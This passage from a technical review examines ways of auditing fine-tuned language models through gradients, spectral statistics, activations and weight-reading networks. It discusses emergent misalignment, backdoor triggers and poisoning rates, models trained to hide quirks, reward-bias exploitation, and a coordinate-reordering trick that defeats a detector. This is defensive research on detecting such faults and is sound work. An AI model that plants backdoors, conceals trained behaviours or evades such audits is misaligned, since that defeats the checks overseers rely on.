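| Training step | Correlation, insecure | Average movement, insecure | Correlation, educational | Average movement, educational |
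|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 37.4 nats | 0.77 | 34.5 nats |
| 100 | 0.79 | 38.7 nats | 0.78 | 34.8 nats |
| 375 | 0.79 | 39.5 nats | 0.78 | 35.0 nats |

A correlation of 0.79 means the reading accounts for about 62% of the variation between prompts. The rank correlation was only 0.62 to 0.67, so a few prompts with extreme values probably contribute a good deal to the 0.79. Still, the result is impressive for a calculation made before any training.

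The forecast effectively covers fewer than 375 steps. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, 95% of the average movement in the margins had happened by step 20, so a forecast that held then should also hold at the end. A longer run with a higher learning rate would be a harder test.

More importantly, the correlations are across prompts within one dataset. They show that an auditor can tell which prompts' margins are easy to move, and these are mostly the same prompts whatever the training data. The reading for one version of the code predicted the movement under the other version nearly as well as the other version's own reading did. An auditor could use this to choose sensitive test prompts, but a platform deciding which customer's dataset to worry about needs a comparison between datasets.

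The experiment provides only one comparison for that. Insecure code raised the average margin by 4.5 nats more than educational code, so the first step ranked the two correctly, but a random guess would do so half the time.

The models' own answers had the opposite order. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each model to the eight standard emergent-misalignment questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate was 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. The educational rate was higher for every seed at both checkpoints examined. However, the reversal is not established, because the intervals are wide (0% to 15% for one of the insecure models) and three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer.

 

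Two things may explain why the margins did not match the models' answers. The average margin rose from about −79 nats to about −40 during training, so the models usually still gave the aligned answer a far higher probability. A model can also misbehave in different words from those in the fixed answers.

### The updates of finished misaligned models

Nadaf also multiplied the margin gradient by the finished updates of the three misaligned models. The test should have favoured these models because they had written the test answers, and training had raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by about 118 to 120 nats in each. Yet the cosines between the gradient and these updates were roughly 0.003, which is five to seven times lower than for a first step on insecure code and also lower than for a first step on harmless chat.

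The paper concludes that the first-order picture describes the start of training but not where it ends up. That may be right, but the comparison is unequal. The first steps change all the weights, while the finished updates are LoRA adapters of rank 32. LoRA's random starting matrix confines the early update to 32 random input directions. For a plain gradient step with 5,120 inputs, this alone would reduce the cosine with any other full gradient by a factor of about √(5,120/32), or 13. The five- to sevenfold gap therefore doesn't prove that training turned away from the margin gradient. The training data also differ, with code used for the first steps and advice for the finished updates.

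An auditor would want to know whether finished misaligned updates score higher than finished harmless ones of the same rank, but the experiment includes no finished harmless updates. It also rescales the updates to a common length, so it doesn't test whether the raw product predicts how far a margin moved. The low cosines suggest that a threshold set on first steps may not work for finished fine-tunes, but they don't show that the method fails.

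### Scoring single training examples

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, applies gradients to a more tractable problem. Training on ordinary instructions can erode a model's refusals, and the paper's score is meant to identify the examples that contribute most to this.

The method needs two directions in weight space. The danger direction is the update from fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe answers, and the safety direction is the update from training on 10,000 safety preferences with DPO. For a training example z, one gradient step on a LoRA adapter with current matrices A₀ and B₀ changes the weights by approximately

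ΔW(z) ≈ −η(B₀∇_A + ∇_B A₀)

where η is the learning rate and ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients of the loss on z. The score adds up, over all adapted matrices m, the difference between two cosines:

score(z) = Σ_m [cos(ΔW_m(z), V_danger,m) − cos(ΔW_m(z), V_safety,m)]

If an example's step has cosines of 0.03 with danger and 0.01 with safety in one matrix, that matrix contributes 0.02.

To test the score, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and drew five groups of 1,000 examples from the highest scores down to the lowest. They fine-tuned a separate model on each group and measured each model's attack success rate. These are the results with a danger direction made from the BeaverTails dataset.

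| Model and data | Highest scores | Second group | Middle group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
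| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With a second danger direction included, harm fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 settings. Five groups in random order would show this pattern with probability 1 in 120. This is much better evidence than a correlation with margins because the outcome is the behaviour of retrained models. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the groups for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and scores from LoRA gradients correctly ordered them for full fine-tuning.

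The way Wang and colleagues chose where to compute the gradients has a serious drawback. They looked for checkpoints where safety was most sensitive to movement along the danger direction, which already requires a pilot fine-tune. In 3 of the 12 settings, they instead used a checkpoint ranked third or fourth because, they explain, scores from the most sensitive one didn't predict the damage consistently. A user who doesn't yet know the damage can't make that correction, so 10 out of 12 is probably too optimistic. The choice of checkpoint can have a large effect. In one setting, starting from an insensitive checkpoint cut the gap in attack success between the extreme groups from 68.7 to 37.3 percentage points.

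The theory behind the score is also weaker than the results and only partly explains why the score works. By the first-order expansion, if an example's step points towards the harmful model, that model assigns the example a higher probability than the starting model does. But this derivation supports the raw inner product, and the score uses cosines. When Wang and colleagues removed the normalisation, the gap fell to 12.5 points and the order no longer held, because examples with short answers received high scores whether or not they did much damage.

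A reward model trained to judge how safe an answer is did surprisingly well from the text alone, with an average gap of 43.8 points from one forward pass per example. The gradient score averaged 49.9 over both danger directions, but only about 44.5 with the weaker one. Its advantage is clearer in the middle of the ranking, where the reward model kept the groups in order in only one of six settings. An older gradient method, which compares each example with the gradients of ten harmful examples and two safe sets, did much worse. In three of six settings, the group it ranked riskiest did less damage than the group it ranked safest. Directions from whole training runs seem to be a better basis for comparison than gradients from a handful of examples, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

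Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights during ordinary fine-tuning and found that they drifted steadily along the danger directions but hardly moved along the safety direction. They attribute the lost refusals to this drift. However, they made the danger directions with supervised fine-tuning and the safety direction with DPO, and the fine-tunes they tracked were supervised. Some of the drift may therefore be common to all supervised fine-tuning. They could have measured how much by also tracking drift along a direction made by supervised fine-tuning on harmless data.

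The drift was a poor measure of severity. On Qwen3-8B, the projection onto the danger direction first rose from 0 to 6 while the safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1.

### Grouping gradients without choosing a behaviour

All these methods require the auditor to name a behaviour first. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, instead sorts the training gradients into groups and looks at what each group has in common. The experiment used Gemma-3 4B with a rank-8 adapter and 5,000 ordinary instruction examples. After computing one gradient per example, Rosser corrected for curvature, so that directions in which the loss is very sensitive don't dominate, and compressed each gradient from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. Sparse dictionary learning then approximates each compressed gradient g_i as a combination of a few shared directions, or atoms:

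g_i ≈ Σ_j α_ij d_j

Most coefficients α_ij are zero, so each of the 500 atoms d_j contributes to the gradients of a limited set of examples. An atom's coherence is the average cosine between the original gradients of its 20 strongest examples.

Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and five exceeded 0.5. The most coherent atoms captured formulaic tasks, such as short factual questions (0.73) and grammar correction (0.67). The atoms grouped examples by task rather than subject, which is promising for auditing because a behaviour like compliance also occurs across subjects. Adding or subtracting an atom in weight space could change behaviour strongly, but coherence was a poor guide to which atoms would do so. One atom with a coherence of just 0.10 raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%.

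The atom labelled "systematic refusal" covers replies that ask for missing input, not refusals of harmful requests. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and an output might well form their own tight atom, but Rosser did not test harmful or poisoned data, and warns that 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours. An auditor needs the training data to compute the atoms.

### Gradients against activations

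When the fine-tuning data are available, activations are an alternative to gradients. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the two on an unintended fault in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused harmful requests before its DPO training, but afterwards it complied with some of them if the user added an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. Goodfire wanted to find the examples that caused this among 378,000 preference pairs.

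Its probe is a direction in the activations. To compute it, the researchers found 150 prompts on which only the later model complied and averaged the difference between the activations for the two models' answers. They ranked the training pairs by the cosine between this direction and the difference in activations between each pair's preferred and rejected answers. The gradient method, adapted from an earlier technique called LESS, ranked the pairs by how well their training gradients matched gradients computed on the same 150 prompts. A language model provided a third ranking by grading the toxicity of the answers.

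Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than the gradient method or the language model did. Scoring the dataset on one H100 graphics processor took about 12 hours with the probe and 128 hours with the gradient method. The language model cost $500, compared with about $30 for the probe and $320 for the gradient method. When the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, however, the gradient method and the language model did better than the probe, so gradients may still be useful for finding the few worst examples.

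The "one tenth of the cost" figure excludes building the probe. Goodfire found the 150 prompts by sampling 100 answers from each model to each of 8,000 requests, both with and without the format instruction, then grading all 3.2 million answers. The gradient method used the same prompts, so it is still at a disadvantage, but the language model needed none of this preparation.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), from the MATS research programme, attempts a broader forecast. The researchers ranked 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, by how strongly a model's answers expressed them, and tried to predict from the training data how fine-tuning would change the ranking. They represented each training example by the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations, by a difference in activations, or by a text embedding from a separate model. They then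 averaged these representations and measured how far the average pointed towards each value.

Most of the correlations between predicted and actual changes were positive. Activations gave the most consistent signal, while text embeddings worked well for supervised fine-tuning on broad data but failed on a narrow set of buggy code. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. The correlations are also harder to interpret because many values, such as respect for intellectual property, show up in the test as refusals and so rise and fall together. A method that predicted only whether a model will refuse more would therefore appear to predict dozens of values. In a new test without refusals, the values still moved together, but less strongly.

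A forecast from data alone can be wrong because it ignores how the model already behaves. In one preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. But the model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written by itself. Anthropic's projection difference avoids this mistake by comparing the data with the base model's own answers. The method also ranks changes without estimating their size, so it can't distinguish a slight shift from open misalignment.

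### What a gradient costs

Computing a gradient, including the backward pass, takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes. Methods like LESS use more because they compute gradients at several checkpoints. With four checkpoints, they would use roughly twelve times as much compute as a forward pass, close to the ratio of nearly eleven that Goodfire measured.

One averaged margin gradient is enough to forecast finished fine-tunes. Computing it takes as much arithmetic as running three fine-tuned models on all 390 answers in Nadaf's test, which is 117,000 tokens per model if each answer has 300 tokens. After that, each further fine-tune needs only one inner product, which takes about as much arithmetic as running a model on a single token.

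In practice the saving is small. Running a 14-billion-parameter model on 117,000 tokens takes on the order of ten seconds on a current data-centre processor. Loading the weights can take longer, and the auditor must load them for the inner product too. The gradient also occupies 56 gigabytes in single precision, and Nadaf warns against lower precision because the result is the small remainder after billions of terms mostly cancel. A direct run gives the exact change in the margin rather than a linear approximation.

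A forecast made before training is more useful because it can replace a training run. The first-step reading uses 64 examples, while the full run uses 6,000. But the margins in that experiment had nearly stopped changing by step 20, so a company could also train for 20 steps, on 320 examples, and measure the margins directly.

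## Norms and singular values of the update

The simplest proxies measure how large the update is and how its size is spread over different directions. They need no prompts, reference fine-tunes or steering directions, and computing them can take less than a second for a LoRA adapter.

### The numbers for one small matrix

The Frobenius norm is the length of the update, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the update into rank-one pieces:

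ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps an input pattern vᵢ to an output direction uᵢ. The u's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each piece. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, which researchers often call the update's energy.

The update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. It is the sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each singular value. The matrix for the larger value has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the matrix for the smaller value has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

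| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | √50 = 7.07 |
| Share of energy in the top singular value | σ₁²/Σσᵢ² | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 50/45 = 1.11 |
| Spectral entropy H | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 0.56 |
| Effective rank | e^H | 1.75 |

The entropy is zero if one piece makes up the whole update, as in plain abliteration, and ln 2 = 0.69 if the update consists of two equally strong pieces. Some papers compute the top share without squaring the singular values, which gives 0.75 here instead of 0.90, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

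For a LoRA adapter, an auditor can compute the singular values of ΔW without decomposing the full matrix. The auditor factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors. The singular values of ΔW are then those of the small r by r matrix R_B R_Aᵀ, multiplied by α/r.

The norms and singular values of ΔW stay the same if its sign is reversed or its input and output directions are rotated. An adapter that strengthens refusals and one that removes them could therefore have the same singular values. An auditor can use these numbers to detect a behaviour only if learning it tends to take a larger or simpler update, and must also rule out differences in the training recipe as the cause.

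### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular directions instead. Their method, WeightWatch, decomposes the updates of the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer. It keeps the top 20 output directions of each, or 40 per layer.

They give a simple reason to expect a backdoor among these directions. Suppose training repeatedly fits one example that always gives a matrix the same input v. Every gradient step then adds a matrix of the form gvᵀ, so the total update has rank one, however many steps there are. Poisoned examples that share a trigger may come close to this case, because the trigger produces similar activations in all of them.

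WeightWatch then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation, keeping separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. It flags a new input if any token falls outside a range by more than 0.01. If all n conversations are ordinary and independent, the newest has the lowest or highest cosine on a given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, and the measured rates were lower.

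| Backdoored models | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning, two words needed together | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 73% | 1.04% |
| Reinforcement learning, one trigger word | 99.8% | 0.70% |

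Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the experiment with three rare words, the figure rose only to 70%.

The full fine-tuning rows are averages over checkpoints saved at steps 100 to 500, but the backdoors were not established until around step 250. Over the later checkpoints alone, the rates for the two-word triggers rise from 56% to 72% and from 73% to 80%. WeightWatch also flagged every prompt containing the single trigger word at step 100, so it can apparently detect that training has taught the model something about a trigger before the trigger reliably changes the model's answers.

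Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models fine-tuned to forget a topic (unlearning). WeightWatch flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of answers to harmful requests from a model trained to disrupt its own activations on such requests. It flagged only 36% for a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

Removing the flagged directions from that model's activations restored some of the lost knowledge. Unlearning had lowered its score on biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2, and the intervention raised it to 56.2. To reach 56.2, Zhong and Raghunathan narrowed the normal ranges until 8.5% of ordinary inputs also triggered the intervention. When only 0.94% did, the score reached only 39.7. This recovery is still better evidence than detection alone, because it shows that some of the directions control the behaviour.

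WeightWatch gets its directions from the weights but needs activations to detect anything, so it suits a company that serves the model and can check each request as it arrives. It is less useful to a platform that screens uploaded models, because the platform's test conversations are unlikely to contain the trigger.

The platform can still look at the conversations with the most extreme activations. Among ordinary instruction-tuned models, these conversations showed an emphasis on equation solving in Llama and on Chinese political ideology in Qwen. For OLMo, they included many requests for image-generation prompts. Because OLMo's training data are public, Zhong and Raghunathan could trace these requests to one of its sources.

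A publisher could defeat the method by reordering the model's internal coordinates, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes subtracting the base model's weights meaningless. The update's norm would probably reveal the reordering, because the weights would appear to have changed enormously.

### Keeping only the strongest piece

If the top singular direction contains the main thing a fine-tune learned, discarding the rest might expose it. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA fine-tunes, each trained to have a quirk and not to admit it. They reduced every matrix of each adapter to its top singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and asked the resulting model 15 general questions about its habits. GPT-5 then read the answers and proposed ten possible quirks. The attempt succeeded if at least one was right.

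The success rate was 85–98% for models that learned the quirk from documents describing it, but 18–38% for models that learned it from example conversations. The researchers suggest that the top piece holds the quirk and the weaker pieces hold the training to conceal it. In the adapter they examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the top piece made up at least half of their energy.

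The difference between the two groups may have a simpler explanation. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models admitted their quirk 59% of the time and the others only 10.5%, so truncation might restore a tendency to admit it that the others mostly lacked from the start. The experiment also doesn't show that the top piece holds the quirk. Truncation makes the whole update smaller, which might weaken concealment more than it weakens the quirk.

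The method also did worse when the model had more hidden behaviors. One adapter had taught a model to exploit 52 biases in how its answers were scored. GPT-5 identified none of them with only the top piece, and three with the top two or three pieces. In one of Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts corresponded to the twelfth singular value of its matrix, so rank-one truncation of that matrix would have removed it.

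### Two detectors for backdoored adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues base their weights-only detector on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, from trigger to fixed response, so it should concentrate the update in few directions. The first version of their paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, added up the updates of the four attention matrices in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B and combined five statistics of the sum: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top share (without squaring the singular values), the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. This detector correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 10%, which would flag many clean adapters on a large platform.

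The revised detector computes the five statistics separately for each of the four matrices, giving 20 features. It classified every test adapter correctly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The most informative feature differed between the models, and the choice of base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did, so each base model needs its own classifier.

The best evidence that the detector responds to the backdoor comes from reading the top singular direction as text. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues projected this direction onto the model's output vocabulary and recorded the rank of the first token from the "HACKED" response among the top 20, or 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters. For backdoored adapters, it was 4.75 when 5% of the training data were poisoned, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%. Strong poisoning therefore puts the response into the top direction.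 The classifier still worked at 1%, even though the response was almost never readable there, so the statistics may reflect something other than the response at that level.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a different signature. The adapters turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The backdoor makes the classifier label an attack as harmless if the prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each adapter, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each of the 196 matrix updates by √(d_in·d_out), which gives the typical size of an entry, and took the standard deviation of these values across the matrices.

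This number alone separated all 30 backdoored adapters from all four clean ones, an AUROC of 1.000. The concentration of the singular values barely separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64. The task may explain why this result differs from that of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. A classifier with two possible answers already learns a simple rule, so a backdoor may not make its update any simpler.

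The clean values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (times 10⁻⁴) and the lowest backdoored value was 1.062, so the margin was small. This gap is about a third of the spread among clean adapters, although Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread. Perfect separation of four clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones is very unlikely to be luck, but four clean adapters are too few to show much about how widely clean values can vary.

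The next table combines Lelle's results for different numbers of poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones. The rows for 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 each come from a single training run.

| Poisoned examples | Standard deviation of the norms (×10⁻⁴) | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.043 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.060 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.101 | 0% |
| 10 | 1.113 | 2% |
| 15 | 1.079 | 31% |
| 20 | 1.085 | 73% |
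| 25 | 1.111 | 100% |
| 50 | 1.133 | 100% |

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples had no working backdoor, yet all three scored above every clean adapter. The one with 10 also scored higher than the one with 25, whose backdoor worked every time. The statistic seems to detect training on contradictory examples, which is useful for identifying suspicious training but doesn't show whether a trigger works.

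The size of the change was also a poor guide to where the backdoor operates. Poisoning enlarged the updates to the MLP's gate matrices most, by 2.9%, and the updates to its last matrices by 1.9%. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on prompts containing the trigger while replacing some of its activations with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of the last MLP matrix in four consecutive layers cut the attack's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, and replacing the gate matrix's output cut it to 10%.

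The method failed on Qwen2.5-7B, where the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.645. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70, although the backdoors needed fewer poisoned examples than in the smaller model. The original statistic depended more on the random seed than on whether the adapter was backdoored. Its values (times 10⁻⁵) were between 5.73 and 6.00 for all adapters trained with seed 1, and between 6.23 and 6.42 for all those trained with seed 42.

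On Llama-3.2-1B, four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, while the standard deviation that had worked on the small Qwen model fell to 0.56. Six adapters are too few for this to be strong evidence. An uninformative statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so about two of 19 such statistics would do so by chance.

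### Training objective and harm in 38 adapters

The backdoor studies compare clean adapters with poisoned ones. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether an adapter's weights also reveal its training objective, and whether that predicts harmful compliance. Paul fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance, so the hypotheses that failed are as informative as those that succeeded.

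The 38 adapters modify the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten healthy ones were trained on the preferred answers in a public dataset. Another 14 were trained with DPO on preference pairs in which Paul had swapped the better and worse answers. Eight of these used harmlessness pairs, so the model learned to prefer harmful answers, and six used helpfulness pairs. Ten more contained steering vectors written directly into the LoRA matrices, and four came from an earlier pilot.

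Paul gave a classifier the norms, stable ranks, entropies and related statistics of each matrix, as well as the cosines between its top output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. The classifier distinguished every pair of objectives with an AUROC of 1.00. The cosines influenced it most, with coefficients about 30 times as large as those of the norms. This fits the fact that singular values contain no information about direction. In a preliminary test on six adapters, norms alone had an AUROC of 0.275 for telling harmlessness from helpfulness training.

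The comparison between the two DPO objectives is the most carefully matched, with the same rank, learning rate, number of examples and range of training lengths. But its test set had only five adapters, three of one kind and two of the other, and a random ordering would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Principal component analysis, which used no labels, gives better support. The main direction of variation among the DPO updates separated the two objectives completely and was almost uncorrelated with training length.

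However, all the DPO adapters used the same random seed. Adapters trained on the same data from the same starting point for 150, 300 and 600 steps are probably close to snapshots of a single run, so the eight harmlessness adapters are not eight independent examples. The analysis may show only that two training runs on different data went in different directions. Repeating it with several seeds would show whether each objective consistently produces its own direction.

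To measure harm, Paul gave each model 330 harmful requests and had a small safety classifier judge the answers. The average attack success rate was 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% after the swapped harmlessness training, and 15.3% after the swapped helpfulness training. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the weight classifier's score and attack success was 0.72, above the 0.60 threshold Paul had set.

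The correlation comes from the difference between groups, as Paul acknowledges. Healthy adapters scored about 0.001 and DPO adapters about 0.999. If every DPO adapter ranked above every healthy one in both score and harm, with a random order inside each group, the expected rank correlation would be 0.73. The observed correlation is therefore not evidence that the score measures severity.

Among the eight harmlessness adapters, the Frobenius norm rose with attack success, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Both increased with the number of training steps, which ranged from 50 to 2,000. In the helpfulness group, longer training didn't clearly increase harm (the correlation was 0.37), probably because it taught a different fault. The norm therefore reflected how much training an adapter had received, and harmful compliance rose clearly with training for only one of the two objectives.

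A low or ordinary norm can be misleading. In Paul's pilot, the adapter trained for 600 steps departed most from healthy behaviour, yet its norm, stable rank and effective rank were within 4% of the healthy average.

The classifier also gave every steering-derived adapter a lower score than every DPO adapter, which shows how badly a classifier can generalise to adapters made by another method. The result doesn't show that a working steering-based attack would escape detection, because the models with steering-derived adapters produced only incoherent text. The safety classifier wrongly labelled 99.4% of this text unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 samples harmful.

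Paul could also identify the objective from activations, using a linear classifier on each layer. The classifiers' directions had a cosine of at most 0.098 with the top output directions of the weight updates. Paul concludes that weights and activations carry independent signals and are therefore unlikely to share blind spots. But the outputs of query and value matrices can't be compared directly with directions in the residual stream, so we would expect a cosine near zero even if both signals came from the same change. Testing for shared blind spots would require comparing the two methods' mistakes, and neither method made any in this experiment.

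### Behaviour or recipe

The studies differ in how well they matched the training of the adapters they compare.

| Comparison | Rank | Amount of data | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, clean and backdoored | Same (16) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lelle, clean and backdoored | Same (16) | 546 examples, plus 15–24 poisoned | Same (200) | Same |
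| Paul, harmlessness and helpfulness | Same (8) | Same (200 examples) | Same range (50–2,000) | Same |
| Paul, healthy and DPO | Same (8) | Not reported for healthy | Not reported for healthy | Not reported for healthy |

The perfect accuracy of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector is therefore the hardest result to interpret. If the backdoored adapters were also trained for longer or on less varied data, the classifier could have learned to detect that difference instead of the backdoor. Paul's comparison of healthy and DPO adapters has a more obvious problem, because the two groups were trained with different methods. The correlation between geometry and harm depends on that comparison.

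Lelle's adapters are well matched, so the small difference in norms at 1.5 billion parameters very probably comes from the poisoned examples. That difference is hard to use on adapters from unknown sources. A threshold set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Separate thresholds for each rank fixed this, and the rank is easy to read from the adapter. The learning rate and number of steps are usually not easy to recover, and a modest change in either could easily alter the norms by more than 1%. Norms and spectral statistics also scored weakly in Bao and colleagues' test with matched refusals, which again suggests that they are hard to rely on for detection.

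### A control for size

The largest part of an update need not explain a behaviour, even when the update as a whole clearly causes it. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) tests this on two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which were fine-tuned from Gemma and Qwen base models. They scored 8.5 and 4.5 percentage points higher than their base models on 1,810 medical exam questions. Adding only the updates to the language model's attention and MLP matrices to the base model reproduced 97% of the gain for Gemma and 118% for Qwen, where the reconstructed model slightly outscored the published one. The updates to these matrices therefore account for the gain that the auditor wants to explain.

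Adding only the MLP updates reproduced 70% of the medical improvement for Gemma and 102% for Qwen. However, in Qwen the MLP matrices account for 87.4% of the parameters examined and 87.8% of the update's energy, so almost any behaviour might appear to be located in them.

The researchers therefore ran negative controls, which should do worse than the MLP matrices if those matrices were special. They drew random sets of matrices from the same update, ten matched on parameter count and ten matched on energy.

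| Part of the update added to the base model | Gemma: share of gain reproduced | Qwen: share of gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | 70% | 102% |
| Random matrices, same number of parameters | 81% | 112% |
| Random matrices, same energy | 56% | 110% |

Removing the MLP updates from the full medical model eliminated more of the gain than removing the attention updates, but the MLP updates are also much larger. The random sets did better on average in three of four comparisons, so the MLP's apparent importance could come mostly from its size.

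The update's effect wasn't proportional to its size either. Adding the whole update at half strength halves its norm and leaves a quarter of its energy, but Gemma still kept about 86% of the medical gain and Qwen 87%. An auditor who saw only the norms would expect a much larger drop.

These updates were also far from low-rank. In the Qwen pair, the average effective rank was 478 for attention matrices and 1,522 for MLP matrices, so one singular direction could describe only a small part of the change. The AuditBench results may therefore not carry over to large full fine-tunes. A control like the one in *Beyond Endpoint Gains* would make the AuditBench experiment more informative. The researchers could discard the top piece of each adapter, scale up the remaining pieces to the same energy, and ask the same 15 questions. If GPT-5 identified the quirks just as often, the top piece would have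 no special role.

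## Models trained to read weight changes

An auditor can train a neural network, called a reader, to predict a property of a fine-tuned model from its weights. The auditor makes many fine-tuned models for which the property is known and uses the weights of each as one training example. The reader learns which features of the weights matter, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a quantity such as a norm or a cosine. Researchers call this weight-space learning.

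### One update, many pairs of factors

LoRA adapters are convenient inputs because they are small, but an adapter file contains B and A, not ΔW. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = B(RR⁻¹)A = BA

so the factors BR and R⁻¹A give exactly the same model as B and A. Doubling B and halving A is the simplest case, but R can also mix the columns of B. The table shows two versions of one small update, with R having rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

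| Factors | Rows of the first | Rows of the second | Rows of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (4, 5) | (3, 0), (4, 5) |
| BR and R⁻¹A | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (−1, −5), (4, 5) | (3, 0), (4, 5) |

A model that reads the stored numbers as one long list has to learn from examples that these two inputs are equivalent, and every adapter has infinitely many such pairs.

*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) was the first extensive study of this problem. Its reader, GL-net, multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ, which shrinks the long side of each factor to about 32. It then multiplies the results to get ΦBAΨ = ΦΔWΨ, a 32 by 32 summary in which R cancels. An ordinary neural network makes the prediction from these summaries.

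*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity before the reader receives any input. It computes the singular value decomposition of ΔW directly from the two factors, which took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 when forming the full matrix. Each piece σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ becomes one token for a transformer, which combines the pieces within each matrix and then combines the matrices. Because flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves a piece unchanged, W2T also fixes a sign convention. When the transformer was given the raw factors instead, its performance fell almost to that of ordinary readers.

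Neither method removes the effect of LoRA's random starting matrix, so a model trained to read weight changes still needs many examples to learn what updates from different runs have in common. It might learn to rely on the output directions, which were very similar across seeds in Nikolich and colleagues' experiment.

### Predicting accuracy

Putterman and colleagues trained 2,000 adapters for Qwen2-1.5B on science questions. Each adapter used a random subset of 19 question sources and random training settings. The readers were trained to predict each adapter's accuracy on a standard test and identify its sources.

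| Reader's input | R² for test accuracy | Sources identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| Singular values only | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Full ΔW | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| GL-net's summaries | 0.987 | 60.5% |

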